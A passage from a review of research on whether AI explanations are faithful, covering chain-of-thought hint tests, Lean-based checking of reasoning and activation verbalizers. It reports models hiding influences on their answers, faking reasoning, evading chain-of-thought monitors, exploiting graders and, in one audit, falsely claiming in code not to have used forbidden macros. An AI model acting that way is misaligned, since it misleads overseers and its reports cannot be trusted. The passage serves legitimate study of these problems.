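Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the model learning the two skills separately. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but it learned to add through the automatic adjustment of its weights. The school method always gives the correct sum, so as long as the model adds correctly, comparing the sums cannot show that the explanation is false.

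The circuit is also an unproven explanation. It comes from a replacement network like those that Ladner and Althoff found unstable under small rewordings. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are successes that capture a small fraction of what the model does. The addition case is good evidence that a stated reason can be wrong, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

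In another of their examples, the evidence better supported the stated reason. When they described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure, a headache and abdominal pain to Claude, it suggested asking about visual disturbances and explained that the symptoms pointed to preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Features for preeclampsia were active before the word appeared in the text. When the researchers suppressed them, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits a competing diagnosis.

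### Hints that the model leaves out

Claude gave its sum before its reasons, so the reasons could not have influenced the sum. Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer, and the answer can depend on it. The chain of thought is therefore a more promising guide to the decision, but it may still leave out something that influenced the answer.

In 2023, Turpin and others introduced a test for whether a model's explanation omits something that influenced its answer. The experimenter runs the model with and without a hint in the prompt, such as a suggested answer to a multiple-choice question. If the answer changes, the hint mattered. The same kind of check confirms a contrastive explanation, but language models usually pick their words partly at random, so a fair comparison takes many runs. The experimenter then reads the chain of thought to see whether it mentions the hint.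 Turpin's team found that the chain of thought often gave other reasons for the suggested answer and left out the hint.

Anthropic researchers repeated the test in 2025 on two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Both often failed to mention hints they had used, with acknowledgement rates as low as 25%, according to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026).

Later figures are higher but depend heavily on how researchers count. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested several families of reasoning models and classified each chain of thought in two ways. By this count, 69.7% acknowledged the hint when a language model judged them, and 82.6% did when keyword matching was combined with a second model. For hints in which the user suggests an answer, the two methods differed by 43 percentage points, presumably because they treat a passing reference to the suggestion differently, and only one counts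 it as admitting that the suggestion affected the answer. Comparing the 25% with either newer figure would therefore be weak evidence about whether models have improved.

In every model family, models acknowledged hints based on social pressure less often than hints that involved breaking a rule. A rough keyword count also suggested that models mention hints more often in the chain of thought than in the final answer, so users who see only the answer would miss some of these acknowledgments.

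To see what happens inside a model when it follows a hint, Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that required the cosine of a large number, which it can't easily calculate, and suggested an answer. The model's written steps led to whatever answer they suggested, and the circuit showed it working backwards from that answer to find an intermediate value that would produce it. On an easier problem involving the square root of 0.64, the model calculated the square root of 64 as 8 and reached the right answer regardless of the suggestion. Both chains of thought looked like ordinary calculation. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) adds that Claude sometimes claimed to have calculated the cosine when the researchers could find no sign that it had. This is weaker evidence because their method misses most of what the model computes.

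Hint tests become less informative as models improve, because stronger models are less likely to be misled by the hint. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) calls this the vanishing signal problem and quotes Anthropic's acknowledgment in 2025 that it had no viable dedicated test of reasoning faithfulness for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gains on hint tests also may not carry over to other questions. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) cites a training method that raised scores by 35 percentage points on a hint test but by only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions.

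### When the answer needs the written steps

Hints are an especially hard test of stated reasoning, because a model can follow a hint without writing anything down. But a model that can't multiply two ten-digit numbers in one go has to write down partial results and use them in later steps. The text is then part of the computation, even if some steps are not logically valid. This suggests that a chain of thought is most informative about the parts of a task that the model could not do without it, and least informative about quick influences such as a user's opinion.

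OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) found that models that are better at predicting text also reason better without a chain of thought, and that some changes to a model's architecture also improve this ability. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* mentions other research from 2026 that examined models' activations and found that some models had settled on an answer early and then kept writing out reasoning for show.

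OpenAI also studies how well models can control the contents of their chain of thought. A model with little control would have difficulty keeping a damaging reason out of it. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading reasoning models had little control. The November study found that reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text written by other models can both increase this control. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but expects chains of thought to become less useful for monitoring as models get more capable.

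Different training might slow this down. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra training stage that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. This improved monitoring in all three models they tested, whose reasoning had become less revealing, for example because earlier training had rewarded brevity or hiding things from a monitor. However, the reward does not depend on whether the text describes the computation that produced the output. A model could get the reward for reciting the school method for addition, which leads to the answer 95, even if it added the numbers another way.

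### Predicting a model from its reasons

The best evidence in favour of stated reasoning comes from a different kind of test by Mayne and colleagues, who reason that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They gave 18 models yes-or-no questions based on seven datasets, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is likely to leave. Each model gave an answer and an explanation. Other models then predicted, with and without seeing the explanation, how that model would answer a question that differed in at most two facts.

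The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, for example, the gain is 10 of a possible 30 points, or about a third. Across 7,000 pairs of questions, every model's explanations helped on average, with gains from 11% to 37%, or about 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy. Using chains of thought instead of the explanations written for users led to the same conclusion. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran a related test with human participants as well as models, and Mayne and colleagues describe the results as positive.

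Any sensible explanation might help an observer, even one written without knowledge of the model's computation. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing the model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

| Family explained | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from another family's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
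| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

A model's own explanations were better than another model's in every family. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves, and the differences are too consistent to be chance. But the other model's explanations produced around nine tenths of the gain. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from reasons any capable model would give for that answer, and only a small part from anything specific to the model being explained.

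Some explanations made prediction worse. In about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one example, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The men died in both versions, which the stated principle does not explain. However, Mayne and colleagues found little sign that models were generally hiding social bias. When the models predicted people's incomes, their explanations were most misleading about education and occupation, while sex, race and age made no difference.

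Even a perfect score on this test would not show that an explanation describes the mechanism, because the rival loan rule would also score perfectly. The test covers ordinary questions where a model has no obvious reason to mislead anyone. Mayne and colleagues leave open whether the results would hold for a model trying to hide its reasoning.

Karvonen and colleagues got a less encouraging result with unexpected behaviour in realistic conversations. In one case, Gemma 3 had to explain code in which the call randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 attempts it gave the wrong range, typically 2 to 9. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the error only once in 30 attempts, so the original names had caused most of the errors. In reasoning models, the researchers found many behaviours whose cause was hard to predict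 even after reading the chain of thought. Training models to predict how edits to a prompt, such as renaming the inputs, would change their own behaviour made them substantially better at it, including on prompts from a source not used in training. Training them to explain their behaviour in their own words gave weaker, mixed results.

The two results are compatible. A question about heart disease lists a few facts that a sensible person would weigh in roughly the same way as the model, so conventional reasons predict the model's answers quite well. The second study deliberately looked for behaviour that a sensible person wouldn't expect, which is unfortunately the kind of behaviour people most need explained.

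### What explanations do to people's reliance

A good explanation should make people more likely to accept an AI's correct answers and less likely to accept its wrong ones. In a 2021 study that Sun cites, Bansal and others had people make decisions with advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong, and did not improve their joint performance with the AI.

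Si and others found a similar problem in 2024, when participants checked factual claims with either a search engine or a language model's explanations. Participants who read the explanations were faster than those who used the search engine and about as accurate overall, but they trusted the model too much when its explanation was wrong. Showing participants arguments both for and against each claim reduced this overreliance but didn't make them significantly more accurate than search engine users.

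People may be more likely to believe a false explanation when its source seems neutral. Miller describes an experiment by Dodd and Bradshaw in which people saw the correct facts of a car accident, then read an account of it that contained false assumptions. They later remembered these assumptions as facts if the account came from a bystander, but not if it came from the driver. A language model has no obvious stake in a loan or a diagnosis, so readers may well treat it like the bystander.

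Explanations can also reduce overreliance. In experiments with mazes in 2023, Vasconcelos and others found that explanations did this when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the problem alone. An explanation can help people check an answer without being faithful to how the model produced it. Claude's account of carrying the one was wrong about how it had added, but anyone who follows the steps can confirm that 36 + 59 is 95. A refused loan applicant can't use a list of plausible reasons to check the decision, because the list wouldn't reveal a mistake.

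## Checking written reasoning step by step

Claude's account of carrying the one derived 95 correctly but misdescribed how Claude had added. Validity and causal role are separate properties of written reasoning. Reasoning is valid if every step follows from the question and the earlier steps, and it has a causal role if the model's answer depended on it.

| | The answer depended on the steps | The model copied 1,296 from the prompt |
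|---|---|---|
| Valid steps | 48 × 20 = 960, 48 × 7 = 336, 960 + 336 = 1,296. Answer: 1,296 | The same steps and the same answer |
| Invalid steps | 48 × 20 = 960, 48 × 7 = 326, 960 + 326 = 1,286. Answer: 1,286 | 48 × 20 = 960, 48 × 7 = 326, 960 + 326 = 1,286. Answer: 1,296 |

The two valid cases contain identical text, so neither a reader nor a program that checks the steps can tell them apart. The copying is detectable only when the steps lead to a different answer, as in the bottom right cell. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) gives a real example from a multiple-choice test, in which the model's reasoning points to option B but the model answers D.

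Researchers can also deliberately produce valid reasoning for a fixed answer. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes training a model on prompts that include the correct answer and ask for plausible reasoning to support it. One question asks for the smallest number of swaps that would make the string 10001111001110 alternate between ones and zeros, or −1 if that is impossible. The prompt gives the answer, −1, which is easy to justify because the string has eight ones and six zeros, and the two counts in an alternating string differ by at most one. This argument proves that −1 is right, even though the model had the answer before writing the argument.

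Models can also settle on an answer early without any such prompt. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) calls this a pre-committed answer. It found a direction in the model's activations that predicted the answer before the reasoning began. Pushing the activations along that direction changed the answer far more than equally large pushes in unrelated directions. An easier test is to check whether the model gives the same answer without writing any reasoning. But *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found such agreement mostly on questions where the model had strong beliefs, while unfaithful reasoning was more common where its beliefs were weak.

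### Translating sentences into logic

To check whether a written step is valid, researchers usually have a language model translate it into a formal language. A solver then looks for a counterexample, much as a verifier does for a network. The step is valid if it can't be false when all the earlier statements are true.

Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCoT*, illustrate this with a question about benefits. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, and a child qualifies if they are under 21 and live with their parent. The model reasons that Charlie is at most 18 in 2023 and therefore qualifies. The first step becomes

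age(charlie, 2023) ≤ 18,

which doesn't follow from the birth year until someone states how age and birth year are related. A language model supplies the missing premise, that a person's age is at most the current year minus their birth year. Since 2023 − 2005 = 18, the solver then accepts the step.

Feng and colleagues say that their system would reject "Charlie is at most 15" because it contradicts the premise that Charlie is at most 18. The two statements are compatible, since anyone who is at most 15 is also at most 18. The solver would find a contradiction only if it also had the premise that Charlie is at least 17 in 2023. Without that premise, the false step is unsupported but not contradicted. The solver uses only the statements it receives, so it can't fill in the missing fact as a person would without noticing.

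The system labels each failed step as contradictory, ungrounded or untranslatable. A chain of thought passes only if every step passes. Feng and colleagues tested the system on reasoning by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model.

| Questions | Chains that passed | Correct answers among those that passed | Correct answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter logic puzzles | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% |
| BioASQ biomedical questions | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% |
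| SARA tax law questions | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% |

Passing the check is good evidence of a correct answer on the logic puzzles but adds little on the biomedical questions. Most chains fail, usually because the system can't find premises to support a step. The premises it does find may also be wrong, because the solver accepts any premise that is consistent with the rest. Another language model rated about 16% of the common-sense premises for the tax questions unacceptable. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their method proves only that the translated steps follow from the translated premises.

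### Checking mathematical steps in Lean

To check mathematical reasoning, researchers often translate the steps into Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks every proof. People can also export the proofs and check them independently (de Moura, 2026, *Lean*).

In *Safe*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) used Lean to check the steps in solutions that Llama 3.1 wrote to 500 problems. They translated 30,809 of the 43,652 steps into Lean, or 70.6% (the paper gives 72.2%, which doesn't match its counts). The rest include steps with nothing to check, such as restating the question. An automatic prover then proved 25,017 of the translations, or 57% of all the steps.

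One step concludes that a shirt that costs $14.40 after a 60% discount originally cost $36. The Lean version assumes that the sale price is 0.4 times the original price, and proves that the original price is 36. Lean checks the arithmetic but not whether "60% off" means multiplying by 0.4. If the translator had written 0.6, Lean would have accepted a proof that the shirt originally cost $24. A language model that compared the translations with the original steps judged 18.6% of them to be poor matches.

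Liu and colleagues also used the Lean results to pick the best of five solutions. On a test of 500 problems, Llama 3.1 got 49.1% right with a single attempt. Choosing by the Lean results alone raised this to 55.1%, and choosing with an ordinary learned scorer raised it to 58.1%. Combining the two gave 60.0%, about two points more than the scorer alone.

Whole answers seem harder to translate into Lean than single steps. In *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), 52.8% of 1,403 candidate answers had no Lean version, and Lean confirmed only about 10%.

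*LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) checks each step while the model is still reasoning and makes it try again from the point of failure. On tax law questions, this cut GPT-4o-mini's share of unverified steps from 32.6% to 10.8% and raised its accuracy from 60.3% to 73.2%, but Gemini 2.5's unverified share on the same questions rose from 55.0% to 68.4%. These shares combine steps that failed the check with steps that the system couldn't translate, so they don't show how often the models reasoned badly. Retrying may also make the finished argument sounder than the one the model first wrote, so the final text may not show how well the model reasons without the checks.

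### Failed checks and silent corrections

When a written proof fails a formal check, the fault is often in the formal version rather than the reasoning. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) had models write proofs in which each sentence came with its own Lean code, without seeing Lean's response. Another model, which didn't know the results, then looked for errors in the sentences. It reported errors in 1 of 52 proofs that had passed and in only 27 of 47 that had failed. The passes were so reliable partly because an earlier review had removed proofs whose sentences and code disagreed.

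Without such a review, a translator can hide the errors that the check is supposed to find. In *LeanSide*, Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026) built a system that checks undergraduates' proofs, and had experts compare the students' steps with the Lean versions. The translation misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps (about 2%), but 22 of 117 wrong steps (about 19%). In 12 cases, it had corrected a small mistake. For example, a student might leave out a transpose and multiply matrices whose dimensions don't match. That statement doesn't compile in Lean, so the translator, which revises its code until it compiles, puts the transpose back. Lean then approves a step that the student didn't write. A translator that works this way would probably repair a language model's mistakes too.

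Some systems also check the translation. *HERMES* (2025) describes translating each Lean statement back into words and using a language model to check whether it matches the original step. *SymDiag* (2026) proposes translating each step in two ways and flagging disagreements. Both should catch careless errors, but two translations can contain the same misreading, and the matching still depends on a language model.

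### Running the reasoning as a program

Another approach gives the written steps a causal role by running them. In Faithful Chain-of-Thought, which Lyu and others introduced in 2023, a language model writes its reasoning as a program, and a conventional solver or interpreter runs the program to get the answer. For Charlie, the program could be a single line:

qualifies = (2023 − 2005 < 21) and lives_with_parent

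With lives_with_parent set to true, the result is true. Changing the age limit from 21 to 18 makes the result false, because an age of 18 is not less than 18, so the answer depends on the limit. The step from program to answer is faithful by construction, because the system gets its answer by running the program. Plain-English comments beside the code don't affect the result, so they remain informal.

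*Logic-LM* (2023) divides the work in the same way for logic problems, and guarantees faithful reasoning "as long as the problem formulation is correct". Its last stage turns the solver's result back into words, using either fixed rules or a language model. If it uses a language model, that stage would also need checking.

The path from the question to the program has no such guarantee. A neural network read the document and wrote 21, and the program doesn't record why. A network that had already settled on "yes" could even write a program that returns "yes". The program would still faithfully describe the final calculation, but the network would have made the decision before writing it.

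We also cannot prove that the program means the same as an English question, because a proof would need an exact version of the question to compare it with, and producing that version is the translator's job. Suppose Charlie studies in another city and comes home for the holidays. Whether he "lives with" Bob is a legal question, but the program must treat it as either true or false.

More recent systems try to handle translation errors. *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (2026) starts from an idealized case in which the translation has no errors or ambiguity, then adds a looser form of logic for faulty translations or questions with no unique answer. In *SymbolLKG* (2026), a language model writes code for a solver and revises it whenever the code produces an error message. The paper describes the output as "a rigorous formal proof" or a logically valid assignment. That is true of the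 problem as coded, but error messages reveal only code that doesn't run, so they would miss a program that multiplied the shirt's price by the wrong number. *Grading the Graders* (2026) similarly says that repeating a calculation certifies the calculation but not the answer.

### Machine-checked proofs of open problems

The mathematics that AI systems produced in 2026 is a clear example of a checked argument that doesn't explain the network that produced it. The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems* reports that OpenAI supplied a Lean certificate and a chain-of-thought walkthrough with each solution. Anyone can verify the theorem by running the certificate in Lean, but the certificate contains no claim about the model. The walkthrough may describe how the model found the proof, but checking the theorem in Lean doesn't test that description.

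Translation is a much smaller problem here than in step checking. Mathematicians have to confirm that the Lean statement of the theorem, including its definitions, expresses the original problem. They don't have to match each line of the proof to an English sentence, because any valid proof of that statement is enough.

For the same reason, the proof shows little about how the network found it. One model might adapt a proof from another field and a second might try thousands of combinations, but if both arrived at the same proof, their Lean files would be identical. A human explanation added later doesn't show how the network found the proof either. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes a process at the company Axiom in which its system writes a proof in Lean, a separate program checks it, and mathematicians then write an academic explanation. The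 mathematicians explain why the theorem is true, which they can do without knowing anything about the network.

Some mathematicians argue that checking a solution doesn't amount to understanding the mathematics. In September 2026, Tao published a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics (*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, 2026). They accept that AI can solve major open problems, but regard solving problems as a proxy for the real aim of "conceptual understanding and insight" (quoted in Cornelißen, *25 Fields-Medaillen gegen das Benchmark-Rennen*, 2026). Solving a famous problem marked progress because whoever solved it had usually found a new method. The signatories worry that rapid true-or-false verdicts will break this link between solving problems and understanding, since mathematicians need time to discuss a new result and simplify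 it until students can learn it.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that this work can be done after an AI has produced a proof. He agrees that understanding is what matters, but says mathematicians already rely on proofs too long for one person to absorb, such as the classification of finite simple groups, which takes up thousands of pages written over decades. He expects groups of mathematicians to interpret AI proofs as they have interpreted human ones. Google DeepMind builds AI systems that write proofs, but his argument doesn't depend on that.

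An earlier case offers some support to both sides. In 2020, Peter Scholze, who later signed the declaration, asked for a formal check of one of his proofs because he still had small doubts about it. A team led by Johan Commelin confirmed the proof in Lean with only minor corrections, and simplified it without fully understanding it. But Scholze could explain the ideas behind his proof, whereas there may be no one who can do that for a proof produced by a network.

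## Descriptions of internal activations in plain language

Some researchers train a second language model, called an activation verbalizer, to describe a target model's activations in words. They use activations because these are part of the computation that produced the target model's answer, while the model's stated reasons, or even a valid proof, can differ from that computation.

Activations may contain information that the target never writes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a case from Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos Preview. The model was told not to use macros (shorthand for longer pieces of code), but it used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it hadn't, without giving a reason for the line. According to the verbalizer, the model was thinking about a grader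 and meant to mislead it. But a person reading only the program might guess the same motive, so it matters whether the verbalizer's explanation is based on a motive present in the activations or is also a guess.

### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained verbalizers to answer questions about activations. An activation oracle is a copy of the target model with a small set of extra trained weights. To use one, a researcher runs the target on a text and saves the activations from one layer, which give a list of numbers v for each token. The researcher then writes a prompt containing the layer's number, a placeholder for each saved activation and a question, such as whether the text is positive. After the oracle's second layer, the program takes the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder and changes it to

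h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖,

where ‖v‖ is the length of v. This adds the direction of v at the length of h, so activations from any layer arrive at a size the oracle can handle. The oracle then writes its answer in the usual way.

The oracles learned from about a million examples with known answers. Some were questions about an instruction the target had received, such as to act like a pirate, paired with activations from the conversation that followed. Others were yes-or-no questions from seven existing datasets, such as whether a statement is true. In the largest group, the oracles had to predict up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the saved activations. Examples of this kind can be made from any text, and adding them improved most results.

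Karvonen and colleagues also tested the oracles on models trained to withhold information. For the game Taboo, each of 20 models had learned to give hints about one word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that examines a model's internals. With a model that had learned to follow coded instructions without revealing them, the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best such method. It also beat the earlier methods at identifying which gender a model assumed its user to be. On one of these three tasks, however, it did worse than simply having the model complete a message that began "The secret is".

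A fourth test used models retrained to give bad advice on one subject, such as risky investments. An auditing program compared their activations before and after retraining, and the oracle helped it identify the subject about as well as an existing interpretability tool did.

These results are impressive because the oracles had never seen activations from a retrained model and the Taboo words did not appear in the prompts. But an oracle that names the right word 21% of the time is usually wrong, and its wrong answers are as fluent as its right ones. The question can also mislead an oracle. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, rewording a question changed scores by about ten percentage points. When asked about a model's response to a query on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle made up a rationale about memorable brand names.

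### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes a model's internal activations without needing a question, which helps when an auditor doesn't know what to ask. For example, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, few people would have thought to ask whether the model represented the user as a Russian speaker. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian well before the reply began, and this clue led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to malformed training data.

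An NLA consists of two models adapted from copies of the target. The verbalizer reads a fixed prompt in which an activation h takes the place of one token, and writes a description z of four or five short passages. The reconstructor sees only z and tries to recover the numbers in h. Training aims to minimise

L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²,

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

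FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. An FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means that the reconstructor does no better than always answering h̄.

The loan network can serve as a small example. Suppose a verbalizer writes only "steady income" or "no steady income", and the reconstructor answers with the average activations of each group, which are (2.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.5). Over the eight applicants, the average squared error is 0.375. Always answering with the overall average, (1.5, 0.25), gives an error of 1.4375. The FVE is therefore 1 − 0.375/1.4375, or about 0.74, although the descriptions leave out two of the three facts. (Real NLAs first scale every activation to length 1, which this example skips.)

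The verbalizer wrote nonsense when it and the reconstructor started as unmodified copies of the target model, so training begins with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 read many snippets of text and summarised what a model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. The verbalizer learned to write these summaries from the target's activations, and the reconstructor learned to predict the activations from the summaries. After the warm start, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) was typically 0.3 to 0.4.

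The next stage is reinforcement learning. In the version for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and each description receives a reward of −‖h − AR(z)‖². The algorithm makes descriptions that score above their group's average more likely and the others less likely. In the same step, the reconstructor learns from the new descriptions by ordinary regression. A penalty keeps the verbalizer from drifting too far from its warm-start style. The finished NLAs for three Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

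### Why good reconstruction doesn't make a sentence true

Suppose the loan verbalizer instead wrote "recent default" for everyone with a steady income and "clean record" for everyone else, and the reconstructor learned to decode those labels. The FVE would still be 0.74, but the applicant (1, 1, 0), whose record is clean, would be described as having a "recent default". *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that any consistent relabelling of this kind leaves every reconstruction score unchanged. Even a perfect score therefore doesn't guarantee that the descriptions are true when read in their ordinary sense.

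Real NLAs don't seem to rely heavily on such a code. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their passages or translated them into French, the FVE fell only slightly. This is probably due largely to the warm start, because some early runs without it degenerated into garbled text while the FVE kept rising.

False claims can persist even when the descriptions don't use a code. A made-up detail doesn't hurt reconstruction if the reconstructor ignores it, and a false detail can even help. For example, a description that names the wrong king for a text about a Korean dynasty still points the reconstructor towards Korean history. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) examines this case by reversing single claims and measuring the effect on reconstruction. Reconstruction can depend on a claim's wording even when the claim is false. Denamganaï also cites an experiment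 by Zhang and Turner in which an NLA given a warm start on implausible descriptions reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a normal NLA. However, a judge found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the normal NLA.

### Evidence that the descriptions reflect the model

To test whether descriptions are related to what a model does next, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". At the line break, the NLA's description already mentioned a rabbit, and the model's next line ended with "a starving rabbit". They then edited the description, changing the rabbit to a mouse, "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and they added the difference to the model's own activation at the line break. When the added difference was large enough, the model stopped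 using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The edit worked about half the time, and some of the new lines were garbled.

A second experiment avoids the objection that pushing a model towards the word "mouse" will make it write "mouse" whether or not it had a plan. The model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one token and applied the difference as before. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and a random push of the same kind had less effect. The set-up is fragile, and the result doesn't seem to replicate on the public version of the model.

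Other methods often support the NLA's descriptions. In one test, a tool was rigged to return 492 for a problem whose answer was 491, and Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out 491 before using the tool. A circuit traced with sparse autoencoder features supported this, with an "ends in 91" feature from before the tool call outweighing an "ends in 92" feature from the tool's output. Across many descriptions, such features generally supported the NLA's claims, but mostly at the level of themes, because the features are broad and the claims are often specific.

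NLAs also picked up suspicions of being tested that the model did not state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each of Claude's responses in 16 evaluations and checked whether any of the descriptions referred to being tested. In ten of the evaluations, more than 5% of responses had such a description, and in seven of those the model itself never mentioned a test. The rate for ordinary coding sessions was 4% (two out of 50), and both sessions were about designing evaluations. A verbalizer that only recognised well-known benchmarks would produce much the same pattern, but that is less likely to explain why adding a direction for "being tested" to the model's activations raised the rate and subtracting it lowered the rate.

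### How often the descriptions are false

The same NLAs regularly describe text that isn't in the input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model check the Opus NLA's claims against the text the target model had read. Many were false, and across the three Claude NLAs the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat through training, even as reconstruction improved. Themes were correct more often than names or quotations. A claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens, so the team looks for themes and repeated claims when reading NLA descriptions.

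The team calls the reconstructor only a weak check on whether any single claim is true. Deleting a false claim should do little harm to the reconstruction, and deleting true claims did hurt it more on average, but the difference was noisy.

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) examined the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. They found that between 76% and 93% of the NLAs' claims were unsupported or contradicted by the input text. For a text stating that the singer Jonn Hart's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell, one description included the names "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". These invented names share some letters with the real surname, which may be why they were useful to the reconstructor. Another model could still answer questions about the text's topic, sentiment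 or grammar from the descriptions alone, with 79% to 86% accuracy.

When Lek and colleagues trained their own NLAs by the same recipe, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved, whereas the rate stayed flat for the Claude models. Different target models or judges could explain the discrepancy. The 76% to 93% range also probably overstates how much is false, because a correct report of a plan, such as a plan to write "rabbit", would have no support in the text so far. Auditors care most about these claims but can't check them against the text.

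### The verbalizer's own knowledge

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, make the more basic objection that a verbalizer may answer questions without conveying anything about the target model's internal state. The verbalizer is itself a language model with a great deal of general knowledge, so if the activations let it recover the input text, it can answer from that text and what it already knows. Li and colleagues call information privileged if it is available from a model's internals but not from its inputs and outputs.

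Li and colleagues started with questions that earlier researchers had used to show that verbalizers work, such as which currency a country uses. A verbalizer trained with LatentQA, the forerunner of activation oracles, averaged 64% on activations from a Llama model. The same Llama model also averaged 64% when given only the input text. With a Ministral model, the average was 68% from the text alone and 61% from the verbalizer. They also trained a model to reconstruct the input from the activations, and answers based on its reconstructions matched the verbalizer on most tasks.

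In a stricter test, the target model was trained on facts about fictional people and the verbalizer was not. The verbalizer got a person's country right 72% of the time when the countries fitted the names, but only 3% of the time when the facts were shuffled so that names were no longer a clue. With invented names, countries, foods and games, it got nothing right. The roles were then reversed, with only the verbalizer trained on the invented facts. A faithful verbalizer should have had nothing to report, but this one gave the "right" answers 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the question. Some of these may have been lucky guesses, but the target's activations can't have contained the facts.

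Karvonen and colleagues responded to an earlier version of this work by running the shuffled test on their oracles, with a more varied training set. Accuracy on open models rose from about 5% without training to about 14%, and reached 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5. These results and the Taboo results show that verbalizers can convey some privileged information, though not reliably.

Denamganaï explains that a model computes its activations from its input and its weights, so someone who knew the weights could in principle work out every activation from the text. For readers who don't know the weights, a description of the activations can add to the text only by conveying information about the weights, such as a secret word learned in training. Tests about facts stated in the text therefore can't show that a verbalizer conveys privileged information.

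A secret in a description can come from the verbalizer's weights rather than from the activations it describes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built an NLA for a version of Claude that had been trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scored it. Auditing agents using the NLA found the cause of the model's behaviour without access to its training data. But the NLA began as a copy of the same model, so its verbalizer had the secret in its weights. This matters for determining whether the secret influenced a particular answer, although it may not matter to an auditor who only wants to find the secret.

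Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. Qwen worked from either the text or an NLA's descriptions of its activations. For nearly all of 32 ways of asking, it did better with the descriptions. Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, did much better with only the text than Qwen did with the descriptions. The descriptions therefore contained information that Qwen couldn't report from the text, but that a stronger model could have found there.

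### How confident a verbalizer should be

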